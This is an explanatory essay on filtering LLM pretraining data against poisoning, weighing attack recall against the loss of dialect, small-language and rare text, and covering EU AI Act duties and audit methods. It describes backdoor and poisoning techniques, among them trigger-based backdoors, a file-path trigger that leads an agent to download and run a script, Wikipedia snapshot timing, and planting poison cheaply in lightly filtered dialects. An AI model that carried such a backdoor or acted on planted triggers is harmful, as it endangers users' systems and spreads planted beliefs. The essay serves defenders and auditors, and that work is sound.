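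A filter's ability to distinguish poison from clean data can therefore matter far more than how much data it removes. For web text, the pretraining pipelines tested so far removed poison at almost the same rate as comparable clean pages. Tightening such a filter reduces coverage and adds very little security.

### When both errors fall on the same people

The model so far assumes that the victims of an attack and the people whose text is filtered out are different groups. In a small language they may be the same. Graf and colleagues argue that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the web text of a lower-resource language, one with little text available. They did not measure this, but a simple calculation suggests how it could happen.

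mC4, a multilingual corpus built in the same way as C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment came to about 420,000 tokens. Added to the English part of mC4, they would make up 0.000016% of it. Added to the Javanese part, they would make up 41%.

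How much a small corpus helps an attacker depends on the attack. The gibberish backdoor needed a certain number of poisoned documents regardless of their share of the corpus, so a small corpus does not in itself make that attack easier. It can make planting beliefs easier, because the poison can outnumber the honest pages on a subject, but the benefit may level off as the poison's share grows. In the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained, raising that share a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the planted brand preference only from 11.2 to 19.0 percentage points. However, their corpus was in English, and nobody has repeated the test in a language where poison might make up nearly half of all text.

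The sources for small languages are also easier to poison. Many of their corpora rely heavily on Wikipedia, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) analyzed an attack on Wikipedia in 36 languages. The attacker edits an article shortly before Wikipedia saves the copy that developers download, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. Editions in other languages were often more vulnerable than the English one because it was easier to predict when each article would be saved. The estimated share of content that an attacker could poison was very low for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, but these estimates are lower limits, and the method is more cautious for languages with slower edits.

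Filters also work less well in these languages. *TuBA* (2024), a study of backdoors in multilingual models, points out that developers design most filters for large languages. It warns that malicious text can enter more easily in smaller ones because these filters cannot remove noise from their text effectively. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) adds that one kind of defence needs a good language model, which small languages rarely have.

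Poison in a small language can also affect people who don't speak it:

| Work | Where the poison was | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* | 0.01% of the data for a low-resource language pair | About 20% of attacks succeeded on a high-resource pair |
| *TuBA* | Instruction data for six multilingual models | Success above 90% in more than seven of the 12 languages tested |

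*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) found that poisoning data in a single language also affected other languages in models that classify text as toxic or harmless. It attributes this to multilingual models representing words with similar meanings close together, whatever their language. None of this research planted the poison in a large pretraining corpus, so the rates may not apply there. A developer whose users mostly write in English still has a reason to care about the Javanese data.

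Attackers might also try to harm one group. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a method for making a classifier treat groups less equally without changing its overall performance, and reports that it worked on four kinds of model. A developer who checks only average scores would miss such an attack. They would also miss the loss of a dialect if they checked only a filter's overall false positive rate.

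### Different thresholds for different groups

If a filter removes too much of a dialect, an obvious remedy is to relax the threshold for that dialect alone. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned text in every dialect, but removes 5% of clean standard English and 40% of the clean text in one dialect. Relaxing the threshold for that dialect lowers the share of its clean text removed to 5%, but the filter then catches only 50% of its poisoned text. The figures in the table are again invented and assume 100,000 clean documents in the dialect.

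| | Same threshold for everyone | Relaxed for the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean dialect documents kept | 60,000 | 95,000 |
| Poisoned dialect documents needed for 250 to survive | 2,500 | 500 |
| Survivors if the attacker plants 2,500 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Poison's share of the remaining dialect text | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Loosening the threshold keeps 35,000 more documents for the dialect's speakers, but it also cuts the number an attacker must plant in the dialect from 2,500 to 500. The strict threshold therefore helps only against an attacker who can plant at least 500 documents but fewer than 2,500, such as somebody who writes a thousand posts by hand. Graf and colleagues think that an attacker could post automated comments on hundreds of thousands of pages. Against that attacker, the strict threshold would give little protection, and the dialect's speakers would still lose the 35,000 documents.

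A relaxed threshold for one group can weaken protection for everyone. If a backdoor works in standard English after an attacker plants it in the dialect, as the transfer results suggest it might, the attacker will use whichever variety is cheapest:

documents needed = the smallest value of n ÷ (1 − recallⱼ) over all groups j

Here n is the number of poisoned documents that must survive filtering. The developer's filter may catch 90% of poisoned documents in nearly all of the corpus, but an attacker could still poison the whole model with only 500 documents in the dialect. A planted belief that affects only answers in the dialect would not pose this wider risk.

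The dilemma arises because the filter is worse at telling poisoned documents from clean ones in the dialect. At the original threshold, it is 18 times as likely to remove a poisoned document as a clean one in standard English, but only 2.25 times as likely in the dialect. A developer can remove the same share of poisoned documents from both groups, or the same share of clean ones, but doing both requires a filter that distinguishes them equally well in each group.

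Some pipelines already apply different rules to different groups of text. The *Olmo 3* tools that Graf and colleagues tested set a separate quality threshold for each topic, so a beekeeper's log has to pass the threshold for its own topic. Penedo and colleagues applied stricter rules to smaller languages by running a word-list filter only on them, because sometimes more than 90% of the text identified as a smaller language was actually in a larger related one. They exempted pages whose addresses indicated the right language, but an attacker can also put a language's name in an address.

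Attackers can exploit any exemption that depends on what a page looks like. If a filter applies a more lenient threshold to dialect pages, an attacker could add dialect words to a poisoned page to qualify, while real dialect posts that the classifier fails to recognise would still face the strict threshold. The risk may be greatest for the smallest groups. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) examined poisoning attacks on classifiers trained on two tables of personal data. In the more effective attacks, most of the poisoned records belonged to the smallest subgroup. Although these records were not web pages, a developer should test a lenient threshold with poison written for the group concerned before relying on it.

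### Security first, coverage first, or less reliance on filters

Few researchers defend an extreme position in print, but each side has a serious argument.

The case for putting security first is that an attack is hard to notice and undo. A backdoor can stay hidden until somebody uses it, and Graf and colleagues note that removing poison may require retraining the model from scratch. An attacker can't trigger a gap in coverage on command, and a developer who finds that a model answers questions about bees poorly can train it on more text on the subject. The argument is persuasive when the model is an agent with access to important systems, because one successful attack could be a disaster.

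Developers can fill a gap in coverage only if they notice it and replacement text exists. A developer who puts security first also loses clean data in every training run, including the many that nobody attacks. Li and colleagues' filter removed clean data even from collections that contained no poison, and one attack still succeeded after the filter had removed about nine tenths of its poison.

Supporters of coverage can reply that the loss of clean text is certain, while the attack is only possible. If a filter removes the only page that attributes a flood to a neglected sluice gate, no later training stage can restore that explanation. The argument is strongest when a filter hardly distinguishes poison from clean text, because the losses then add almost no security.

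The argument for accepting all data is weaker as a general rule. If developers filtered nothing, an attacker would need the fewest documents to succeed, and speakers of small languages might suffer most. Accepting everything also favors whoever copies a text most often, since more than half of the documents in the data mixes discussed in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* have at least one duplicate.

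NIST's guidelines support a third view, that filtering should not be the main defense. NIST says that detecting poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult" and that removing suspicious data is less effective against stealthy attacks, which use little poison. It suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding software so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do less damage. Hu and colleagues made a similar case for monitoring what an agent does.

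In the decision model, such protections reduce h, and a smaller h justifies a looser filter. If limits on an agent's permissions prevent 95% of the harm, h falls from 2,000 to 100, and the best threshold in the earlier table changes from medium to loose. The limits make company computers safer, and the looser filter removes less of the dialect's text.

The weakness of this view is that permissions don't protect someone who reads a false statement and believes it. Post-training may help a little, since it removed most of the planted brand preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. However, the slant from Chinese state articles survived post-training in English, so speakers of languages that developers neglect in post-training may benefit less. A company that releases a model for anyone to download also can't ensure that others build safe software around it.

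On present evidence, the third view seems right for backdoors in agents, because outside controls can limit the damage and a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned data. It is less satisfactory for planted beliefs. A developer can reasonably remove a known campaign such as the Pravda network, but a stricter general filter would probably remove more minority opinions than planted ones.

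### What should a corpus represent?

How much weight a developer gives to security and to coverage depends on what they think the corpus is for. A corpus can only be representative of a particular population, which has to be stated, and there are at least four populations a developer could choose.

A developer could try to keep the proportions that a crawler finds on the web, but the web overrepresents people who publish a lot. Finished corpora also have different proportions from the web. English C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news, and most of its documents date from after 2011, so an account of a flood written in the 1990s belongs to a small minority by age alone.

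Giving every speaker equal weight would change the proportions of languages in the training data. Roughly 1% of the world's people speak Javanese, and 1% of 2.7 trillion tokens is 27 billion, about 45,000 times as much Javanese as mC4 contains. Most of that text does not exist online, so no filter setting can meet this standard, but it can guide what a developer collects and protects.

Matching the corpus to a product's users is practical and easy to defend commercially, but people stop using a model that works badly for them. If the developer then treats their absence as a lack of demand, the next corpus will serve them even worse.

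A developer could instead aim for a stated ideal, such as enough text in every language to support a basic level of skill, or several accounts of each disputed event. This is the only option that can correct for unequal access to the web. It also gives the developer the most power over what the model learns. The Chinese team that scores its data for approved values, for example, is also following a stated ideal. If developers published their ideal and their removal rates, outsiders could at least object.

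Keeping each group's share of the corpus the same may be the wrong aim for filtering. If a filter removes 90% of every group's text, the shares don't change, but facts that appeared in only five documents will often be gone. For rare knowledge, coverage matters more than proportions, and a developer could protect it by setting a minimum amount of each group's clean text to keep. For example, the developer might reject any threshold that removes more than a tenth of a group's clean text, unless somebody has checked a sample of the deletions. This resembles the limit that Xu and colleagues put on unfairness, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on exact weights.

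### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act addresses both security and coverage, but not for pretraining corpora in general. Its main rules on data apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

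Under Article 10, the data for such a system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the standard depends on the system's intended purpose and the people it will affect. A system that marks school essays in a region where many pupils write in a dialect would probably need data that covers the dialect, even if it is rare on the web. Developers must also examine their data for biases and identify gaps, and their procedures must cover cleaning, which would include filtering. They may combine several datasets to meet the standard, so text missing from one can come from another.

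According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the article's security rules require providers of high-risk systems to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and these must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article does not require filtering or set a minimum recall. A provider could conceivably filter so strictly to comply with Article 15 that the remaining data failed to meet Article 10. Neither article specifies which would take priority in that case.

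Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both.

| Provision | Who is covered | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk systems under Annex III | Require representative data and suitable protection against poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk systems under Annex I | The same | 2 August 2028 |
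| Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose models | Requires adequate cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 4a | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias | July 2026 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date must follow the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus also wrote this rule into the AI Act itself.

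A company that pretrains a general-purpose language model has separate duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, treats Article 55 as the counterpart to Article 15 for these models. Article 55 covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and unlike Article 15 it doesn't mention data poisoning by name. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

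The rules for high-risk systems may still affect pretraining indirectly. When a company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's maker needs to comply. The maker could use this requirement to ask what the model's developer filtered out. The Act exempts free and open-source components from this duty, unless they are general-purpose models.

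Article 4a of the EU AI Act could make it easier to measure which groups lose text to filtering. Calculating removal rates by ethnicity or religion may involve personal data that EU law specially protects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the new article lets developers of any AI model process such data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could cause discrimination or similar harm. For general-purpose models, the article permits this check but does not require it.

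In the United States, NIST recommends in its voluntary guidelines that developers limit what a compromised model can do and that dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. Anyone who downloads the data can recalculate the codes to check whether the contents have changed. This stops an attacker who buys an expired web address and replaces its pages after the dataset's release, but not one whose text was already there when the publisher calculated the codes.

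NIST also warns that making a system more resistant to attack can make it less accurate and less fair. It therefore advises developers to measure all three properties together when they test a new defence, and to try to break the defence themselves. It gives no threshold or weights for balancing these properties, and it deliberately does not address how an organisation should decide what to build or use given these attacks.

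## What can developers do instead of deleting suspect text?

Most filters make one decision about each page. If someone plants a comment under the village history society's account of the 1953 flood, the filter keeps or removes both. Developers can instead divide the page, give it less weight in training, rewrite it or ask someone to read it. They can also accept that some poison will get through and limit the damage later. Few of these measures have been tested against pretraining poison in published work, and most still lose some people's text.

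### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues suggest that the software that extracts text from web pages should treat comments differently from the main text. It could drop all comments, or filter them separately using signals such as how recent they are. Either way, the flood account would stay in the training data no matter what a stranger wrote in the comments below it. Only 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments, so even dropping them all would leave most of the web unchanged.

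A web page's structure can keep outsiders' text out of a corpus, as it does with adverts. The same team examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because ad networks load their adverts with scripts that the crawler doesn't run. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. About three quarters of the ad units filled with frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read, and none of the text that did appear came from an advertiser. An attacker who buys such adverts therefore gets nothing into the corpus, and developers don't need a filter to judge the wording.

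Comments are harder to separate because they usually sit in the page's ordinary text. On a forum, the replies are the main text, so software that drops everything visitors wrote would delete a thread where beekeepers compare treatments. If the developer exempts forums, attackers can post there instead.

A second proposal is to lower the weight of pages where anyone can post without an account. The team's counts give an idea of whom this would affect:

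| Software found on the page | Pages with comments | Share open to posting without an account |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 317,640 | 20.9% |
| Blogger | 16,480 | 7.7% |
| Facebook Comments | 70,691 | 5.7% |
| vBulletin, for forums | 1,173 | 8.7% |
| phpBB, for forums | 1,651 | 2.5% |

The rule would exclude most forums and mainly affect WordPress sites, many of which belong to individuals and small organisations. Pages open to anonymous posting make up only about 0.8% of the crawl, but nobody has checked whose pages they are. The rule would lower the weight of the flood page because it has an open comment box, even if nobody had ever used it. Lowering the weight of the comments alone would avoid that. Either version would be only a modest obstacle, since an attacker can often create accounts instead of posting anonymously.

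The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those where new comments have appeared. This suits a page that has hardly changed in years. If a remark about printers appears under the flood account, the developer can use an older copy. But a busy forum changes between any two crawls, so the check would flag it constantly, and a new page has no older copy to compare. An attacker can also post early and wait until the comment is no longer new. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these three measures.

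They also want website owners to help. 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so better moderation tools or limits on rapid posting there would protect many developers at once. Requiring accounts would help too, but would put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### What a preference for trusted sources costs

A broader approach is to prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. Hu and colleagues list this as a possible defence, but they doubt that any control over the data will be enough.

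When developers give suspect text less weight, how much a dialect loses depends on where its speakers write. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that 80% of the online text in a dialect is in forums and comments, compared with 10% for the standard variety, and that a developer gives forum and comment text a quarter of its normal weight. The dialect keeps 40% of its weight and the standard variety keeps 92.5%, so a small dialect's share of the corpus falls by more than half. That loss would be larger than the one C4's list of banned words caused for pages labelled African American English. It would also be harder to notice, because the rule doesn't depend on wording.

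The remaining text could also represent the dialect poorly. Published books and news reports may quote a few lines of it, but corpora already lack everyday conversation.

A developer could base trust on a writer's record instead of the publisher's standing. Somebody who has posted about hives under the same nickname for twelve years is unlikely to be part of an automated campaign, even if their real name is unknown. Crawlers would need to save account ages and posting histories, where sites show them. This approach would still penalise newcomers.

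### Weights and caps

Developers can give suspect text less weight in training, which loses less than deletion because some of the text stays. Keeping a random tenth of the pages from a risky group removes as much poison as a filter that catches 90% of poisoned pages, but the clean facts on those pages also appear only a tenth as often.

A developer could keep every suspect page but have the model adjust less to each one during training. No fact would be lost completely, but it is unknown whether a backdoor would weaken in proportion to the smaller adjustments.

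Developers could start by not repeating risky pages, which would lose less text than deleting them. In the Olmo 3 team's published example of how often to repeat pages, the best 5% appear seven times. If 36 of those pages were planted, the model would see planted text about 250 times. That would be as effective as planting about 250 different pages if repeats teach a backdoor as well as new documents do, which is untested. Including pages with open comment sections only once would reduce this exposure without removing any page entirely.

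Developers can cap how much any one source contributes. With a cap of ten documents per site, an attacker would need 25 sites to supply 250 documents. But planted comments are already spread over many sites, and a large network can fill the quota on every site it runs. A cap of 1,000 pages per site would still admit 88,000 pages from the 88 Pravda sites. A cap low enough to stop a small attack would also reduce the beekeepers' forum to a few threads.

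Percentage caps can remove much of the text in small languages, where one or two sites often supply most of it. If a language has 10,000 documents, 6,000 of them from a single Bible site, and no source may exceed 20% of the filtered total, the developer can keep only 1,000 of the 6,000, which leaves 5,000 documents. The remaining text is more varied and harder for one compromised site to dominate, but there is half as much of it.

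### Rewriting suspect pages

The rephrasing test by Graf and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covered all four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' study of post-training. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, in passages of up to 225 words:

| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
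| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording of a text but keep its meaning, so it removes strange strings and keeps claims. This is a problem for defending agents, because the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues designed states its rule in plain prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair, and uses an ordinary file path as the trigger. Their largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of triggered prompts with this design, compared with 3.2% when the poison imitated conversations. A paraphrase would probably preserve much of such a note, though nobody has tried it.

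Rewriting may weaken planted claims more than the 65.3% figure suggests, because only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the question-and-answer layout in which the attacker had put the claim. In separate training runs, Graf and colleagues used only small models. After post-training, claims in that layout still shifted the preferences of the two largest models, but only by 2 to 3 percentage points, while claims without it had almost no effect.

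Draganov and colleagues tested paraphrasing against their subtle fine-tuning poison by having another model rewrite every answer. They compared the results with those from randomly deleting a tenth of the examples. Ronald Reagan appeared as a favourite in 60% of GPT-4.1's answers after paraphrasing, compared with 80% after random deletion, and Stalin in 8% compared with 33%. For the United Kingdom, the figure was only slightly lower after paraphrasing, at 44% compared with 50%, and in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it was higher, at 52% compared with 36%.

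Some of the published examples suggest that rewriting can damage the data. The paraphrasing model turned "bin liners" into "trash bags", and "Oh, love, how dreadful" into "Oh, dear, that's awful". It removed British wording from the data, but the planted preference for Britain survived.

### Does rewriting erase dialect?

Most of the evidence on rewriting comes from studies of writing assistants, not pretraining pipelines, but the task is much the same. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, asked five open models to make texts more professional and grammatically correct, then looked for 108 features of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers, 56.3% of the grammatical features and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary. For instance, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task".

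An instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced the average erasure rate by 29%. That average is about 12% with the ordinary instruction, but counts of individual features give 53% overall, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. In a trial on 200 texts, forcing the model to copy the listed features cut erasure by 47%. A developer using this method would need a list for every dialect, and a rule that copies unusual expressions could easily copy an attacker's trigger too.

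Rewriting also makes different kinds of writing more alike. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models given a general instruction to improve personal stories increased the number of commas by 67%, from about 8 per text to 13. Twelve of thirteen measures of style moved in a consistent direction across written recollections, oral-history transcripts and Reddit posts. A rewritten interview with somebody who lived through the flood might keep the date and the height of the water but lose the person's way of talking.

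Some of this levelling happened before language models became popular. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess an author's native language or variety of English from a research paper's abstract. One classifier was right on 72.8% of papers published up to 2015 and 63.3% of papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of that decline came before 2023. The other's F1 score for British English fell from 0.565 to 0.235, and this classifier mostly mistook British papers for American ones. When the researchers had recent models rewrite abstracts, accuracy dropped by more than it had over the whole period.

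Light editing preserves more of a writer's dialect than heavy rewriting. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) follows one essay through several degrees of correction. After a language model had corrected the grammar, a classifier still recognised the writer as a Hindi speaker. A heavier rewrite cut down the repeated phrase "As we know" and replaced literal expressions with idiomatic ones. Developers could therefore limit the rewriter to small corrections, but these would presumably leave more of the poison in place.

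Rewriting a text can damage its meaning as well as its style. De Timmerman and Demeester cite a 2023 study by Deas and others in which models converted texts between African American English and standard English and often failed to keep the meaning and tone.

A rewriter that handled dialect better might solve part of the problem. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers compared ordinary and steered continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the ordinary one in 9.8%. They also judged the steered version exaggerated in 5.1% of cases and the ordinary one in 35.2%. The researchers steered models continuing a text, and nobody has applied the method to a model that rewrites a corpus.

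Developers can also keep the original alongside the rewritten version. *Recycling the Web* (2025) finds that rewritten documents contain fewer distinct word pairs than the same number of raw web documents, and suggests that the two together cover more than either alone. But this doesn't protect against poisoning, because the original still contains whatever the attacker planted. Rewriting only the suspect pages would leave most of the corpus unchanged, but filters tend to flag dialect pages first.

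### Removing words instead of pages

A token filter removes part of a document and leaves the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests this by filtering out medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The developer can then mask or remove the medical tokens. Masking lets the model read them but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never reads them.

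Token filtering made models as bad at medicine as deleting whole documents did, but harmed their performance in biology less. The gap between the two methods grew with model size. The largest filtered models had 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the one trained with documents deleted, an unfiltered model would need only about a thirtieth of the computing power used to train that model. To match the one trained with tokens removed, it would need less than a seven-thousandth. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and did not affect scores in other subjects.

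A token filter could remove a planted claim about printers from an account of a flood and leave the rest of the account intact. In principle, masking only the command that follows a trigger would stop the model from learning to produce that command.

It is hard to know which tokens to remove. The team's best classifier mislabelled about 11% of tokens, even though medical vocabulary is distinctive and the team had many labelled examples. When they added random errors to its labels, filtering became much less effective, and most of that loss came from the first few errors. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, but this made the models worse in general. Poisoned text has no comparable vocabulary for a classifier to start from.

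A filter that removes surprising tokens would be especially dangerous to rare knowledge. On the flood page, it would remove the local name of the sluice gate and the dialect word for a ditch, and keep the rest. The page would still count as part of the corpus, even though it had lost the only information it added. Developers who use token filters should therefore report which tokens they remove, as well as how many documents.

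### Asking people who know the dialect or the field

Developers can set aside flagged text in a few scarce categories, have people read it, and restore whatever the readers approve. They can't do this for everything a filter removes, because at one minute each, ten million documents would keep a hundred people busy for about a year. In the earlier example of a dialect with 100,000 documents, the filter removed 40,000, which one reader could check at the same pace in about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

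Reviewers are more reliable on some questions than on others. Three native speakers checked 2,000 examples for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. All three agreed in 91.3% of cases on whether two versions meant the same thing, and in 87.0% on whether the original tweet was natural. The native speakers in *Data Caricatures*, by contrast, hardly agreed on what was inappropriate for a model to produce. Developers should therefore ask reviewers narrow questions, such as whether a post is ordinary writing in the dialect, rather than whether it is good enough to train on.

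Dialects also vary by region. The three speakers came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, and the researchers say they need Southern speakers too. Similarly, a linguist can confirm that the beekeeper's log is real English, but only another beekeeper is likely to notice an absurd dose.

Reviewers are better at saving clean text from deletion than at finding poison. The samples of subtle poison looked harmless even to Draganov and colleagues, although they did not formally test human readers. An attacker who writes fluent dialect could get a planted claim past a reviewer who is checking only the dialect. Reviewers also see text one page at a time, so developers should tell them whether the same claim has appeared on many other pages.

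### Defences after pretraining

Defences that act on the finished model appeal to developers worried about coverage because they don't require removing any text from the corpus. One such defence is to continue training the model on clean text. Souly and colleagues tried this with three versions of their German-switching backdoor, all of which initially worked almost every time. After at least 1,700 further training steps, all three were weaker, but to different degrees. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the team draws no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

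Ordinary post-training may not remove a backdoor, since its later stages did not weaken the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent. A much longer stage of training on clean text might work better, but it could also erase rare knowledge, because models gradually lose facts that stop appearing in their training text. If the clean text comes from a narrow set of trusted sources, the flood and the beekeeper's treatment will not appear again.

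Developers can also audit the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had a second model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged the model in every test of the plain pro-Reagan attack, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. An automated tool that questions a model over many turns barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well when the planted preference depended on a trigger. An auditor who suspects a particular subject can ask about it, but nobody will think to ask about every possible subject, such as each brand of printer. Even if an audit finds the poisoning, the model has already been trained and may have to be trained again.

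Agents allow a more dependable approach, because whatever the trigger is, the agent has to run a command to do harm. Hu and colleagues recommend several limits:

- running the agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible
- allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones
- having a classifier check each action before it happens

The researchers propose these measures without testing them. A list of approved commands would easily block the command in their experiment, which downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. The list would not stop a poisoned agent from writing software with a subtle security flaw, which they name as an open concern. These limits give users slower agents and more requests for confirmation, but they don't remove any group's text from the training data.

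### How to audit a filter

If a developer does delete text, an audit can show what the filter removes and from whom. It needs surprisingly few documents. For a removal rate p measured on n randomly chosen documents, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, so 1,000 documents tell a developer as much about a billion as about a million. One workable design has four parts:

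| Part | Sample | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the filter removes | 1,000 removed documents | Within 3 points for any category |
| Measure removal by group and topic | 1,000 documents from each of 20 groups | Within 2 points if the rate is 10% |
| Measure recall | 500 planted documents of each of four kinds | Within 3 points if recall is 90% |
| Compare trained models | 2,000 questions in each of four bands of rarity | Within 2 points if two models differ on a fifth of the answers |

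Reading a random sample of deletions gives a general picture but will miss small groups. In the earlier example, the dialect made up 0.4% of the ten million deletions, or about four documents in a sample of 1,000. In the second part, the developer therefore collects unfiltered documents from each group, runs the filter on them and counts how many it removes. The developer doesn't need to check that every document is clean, because poison is so rare that almost everything removed will be a false positive.

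The groups should include dialects, small languages, specialist subjects and disputed views. Where possible, the developer should identify them from what writers say about themselves, as *AboutMe* did with website owners. A dialect classifier is a poor substitute, because if only 45% of the documents it picks contain the dialect, speakers must read about 2,200 to find 1,000 that do. With 20 groups, one may well have a high rate by chance, so the developer should take a second sample from any group that does.

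All these documents should come from the corpus the developer intends to filter. Draganov and colleagues set their word filter to remove 5% of one clean dataset, but it removed 3.6% of another. The difference could be much larger between a tidy set of instructions and a web crawl.

For the recall test, the developer plants poison in private copies of real pages. The four kinds might be gibberish with a trigger, a false claim in fluent prose, a rule stated in a technical note, and a false claim in a dialect. The people writing the poison should be able to practise against the filter, as a real attacker might. They should also write many separate texts, because 500 variations on one template may all pass or fail together, and the margin of error would then mean little.

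The last part is the most expensive because it requires training models. Developers need at least three versions: one trained on unfiltered text, one on filtered text, and one on text with the same amount deleted at random. The random version separates the effect of losing particular documents from the effect of having fewer documents. All three should train on the same number of tokens, and each needs several runs because two models can differ by chance.

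The rarity bands depend on how many documents supported each answer before filtering, for example up to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. A loss is most likely to show in the middle bands, because a small model gets few of the rarest answers right even without filtering.

The developer can reuse the 20,000 documents from the second part here, as long as it keeps them and any near-copies out of training. It can then compare the models' perplexity on each group's documents to see whether filtering has made a model worse at predicting that group's writing, including on subjects the quizzes don't cover.
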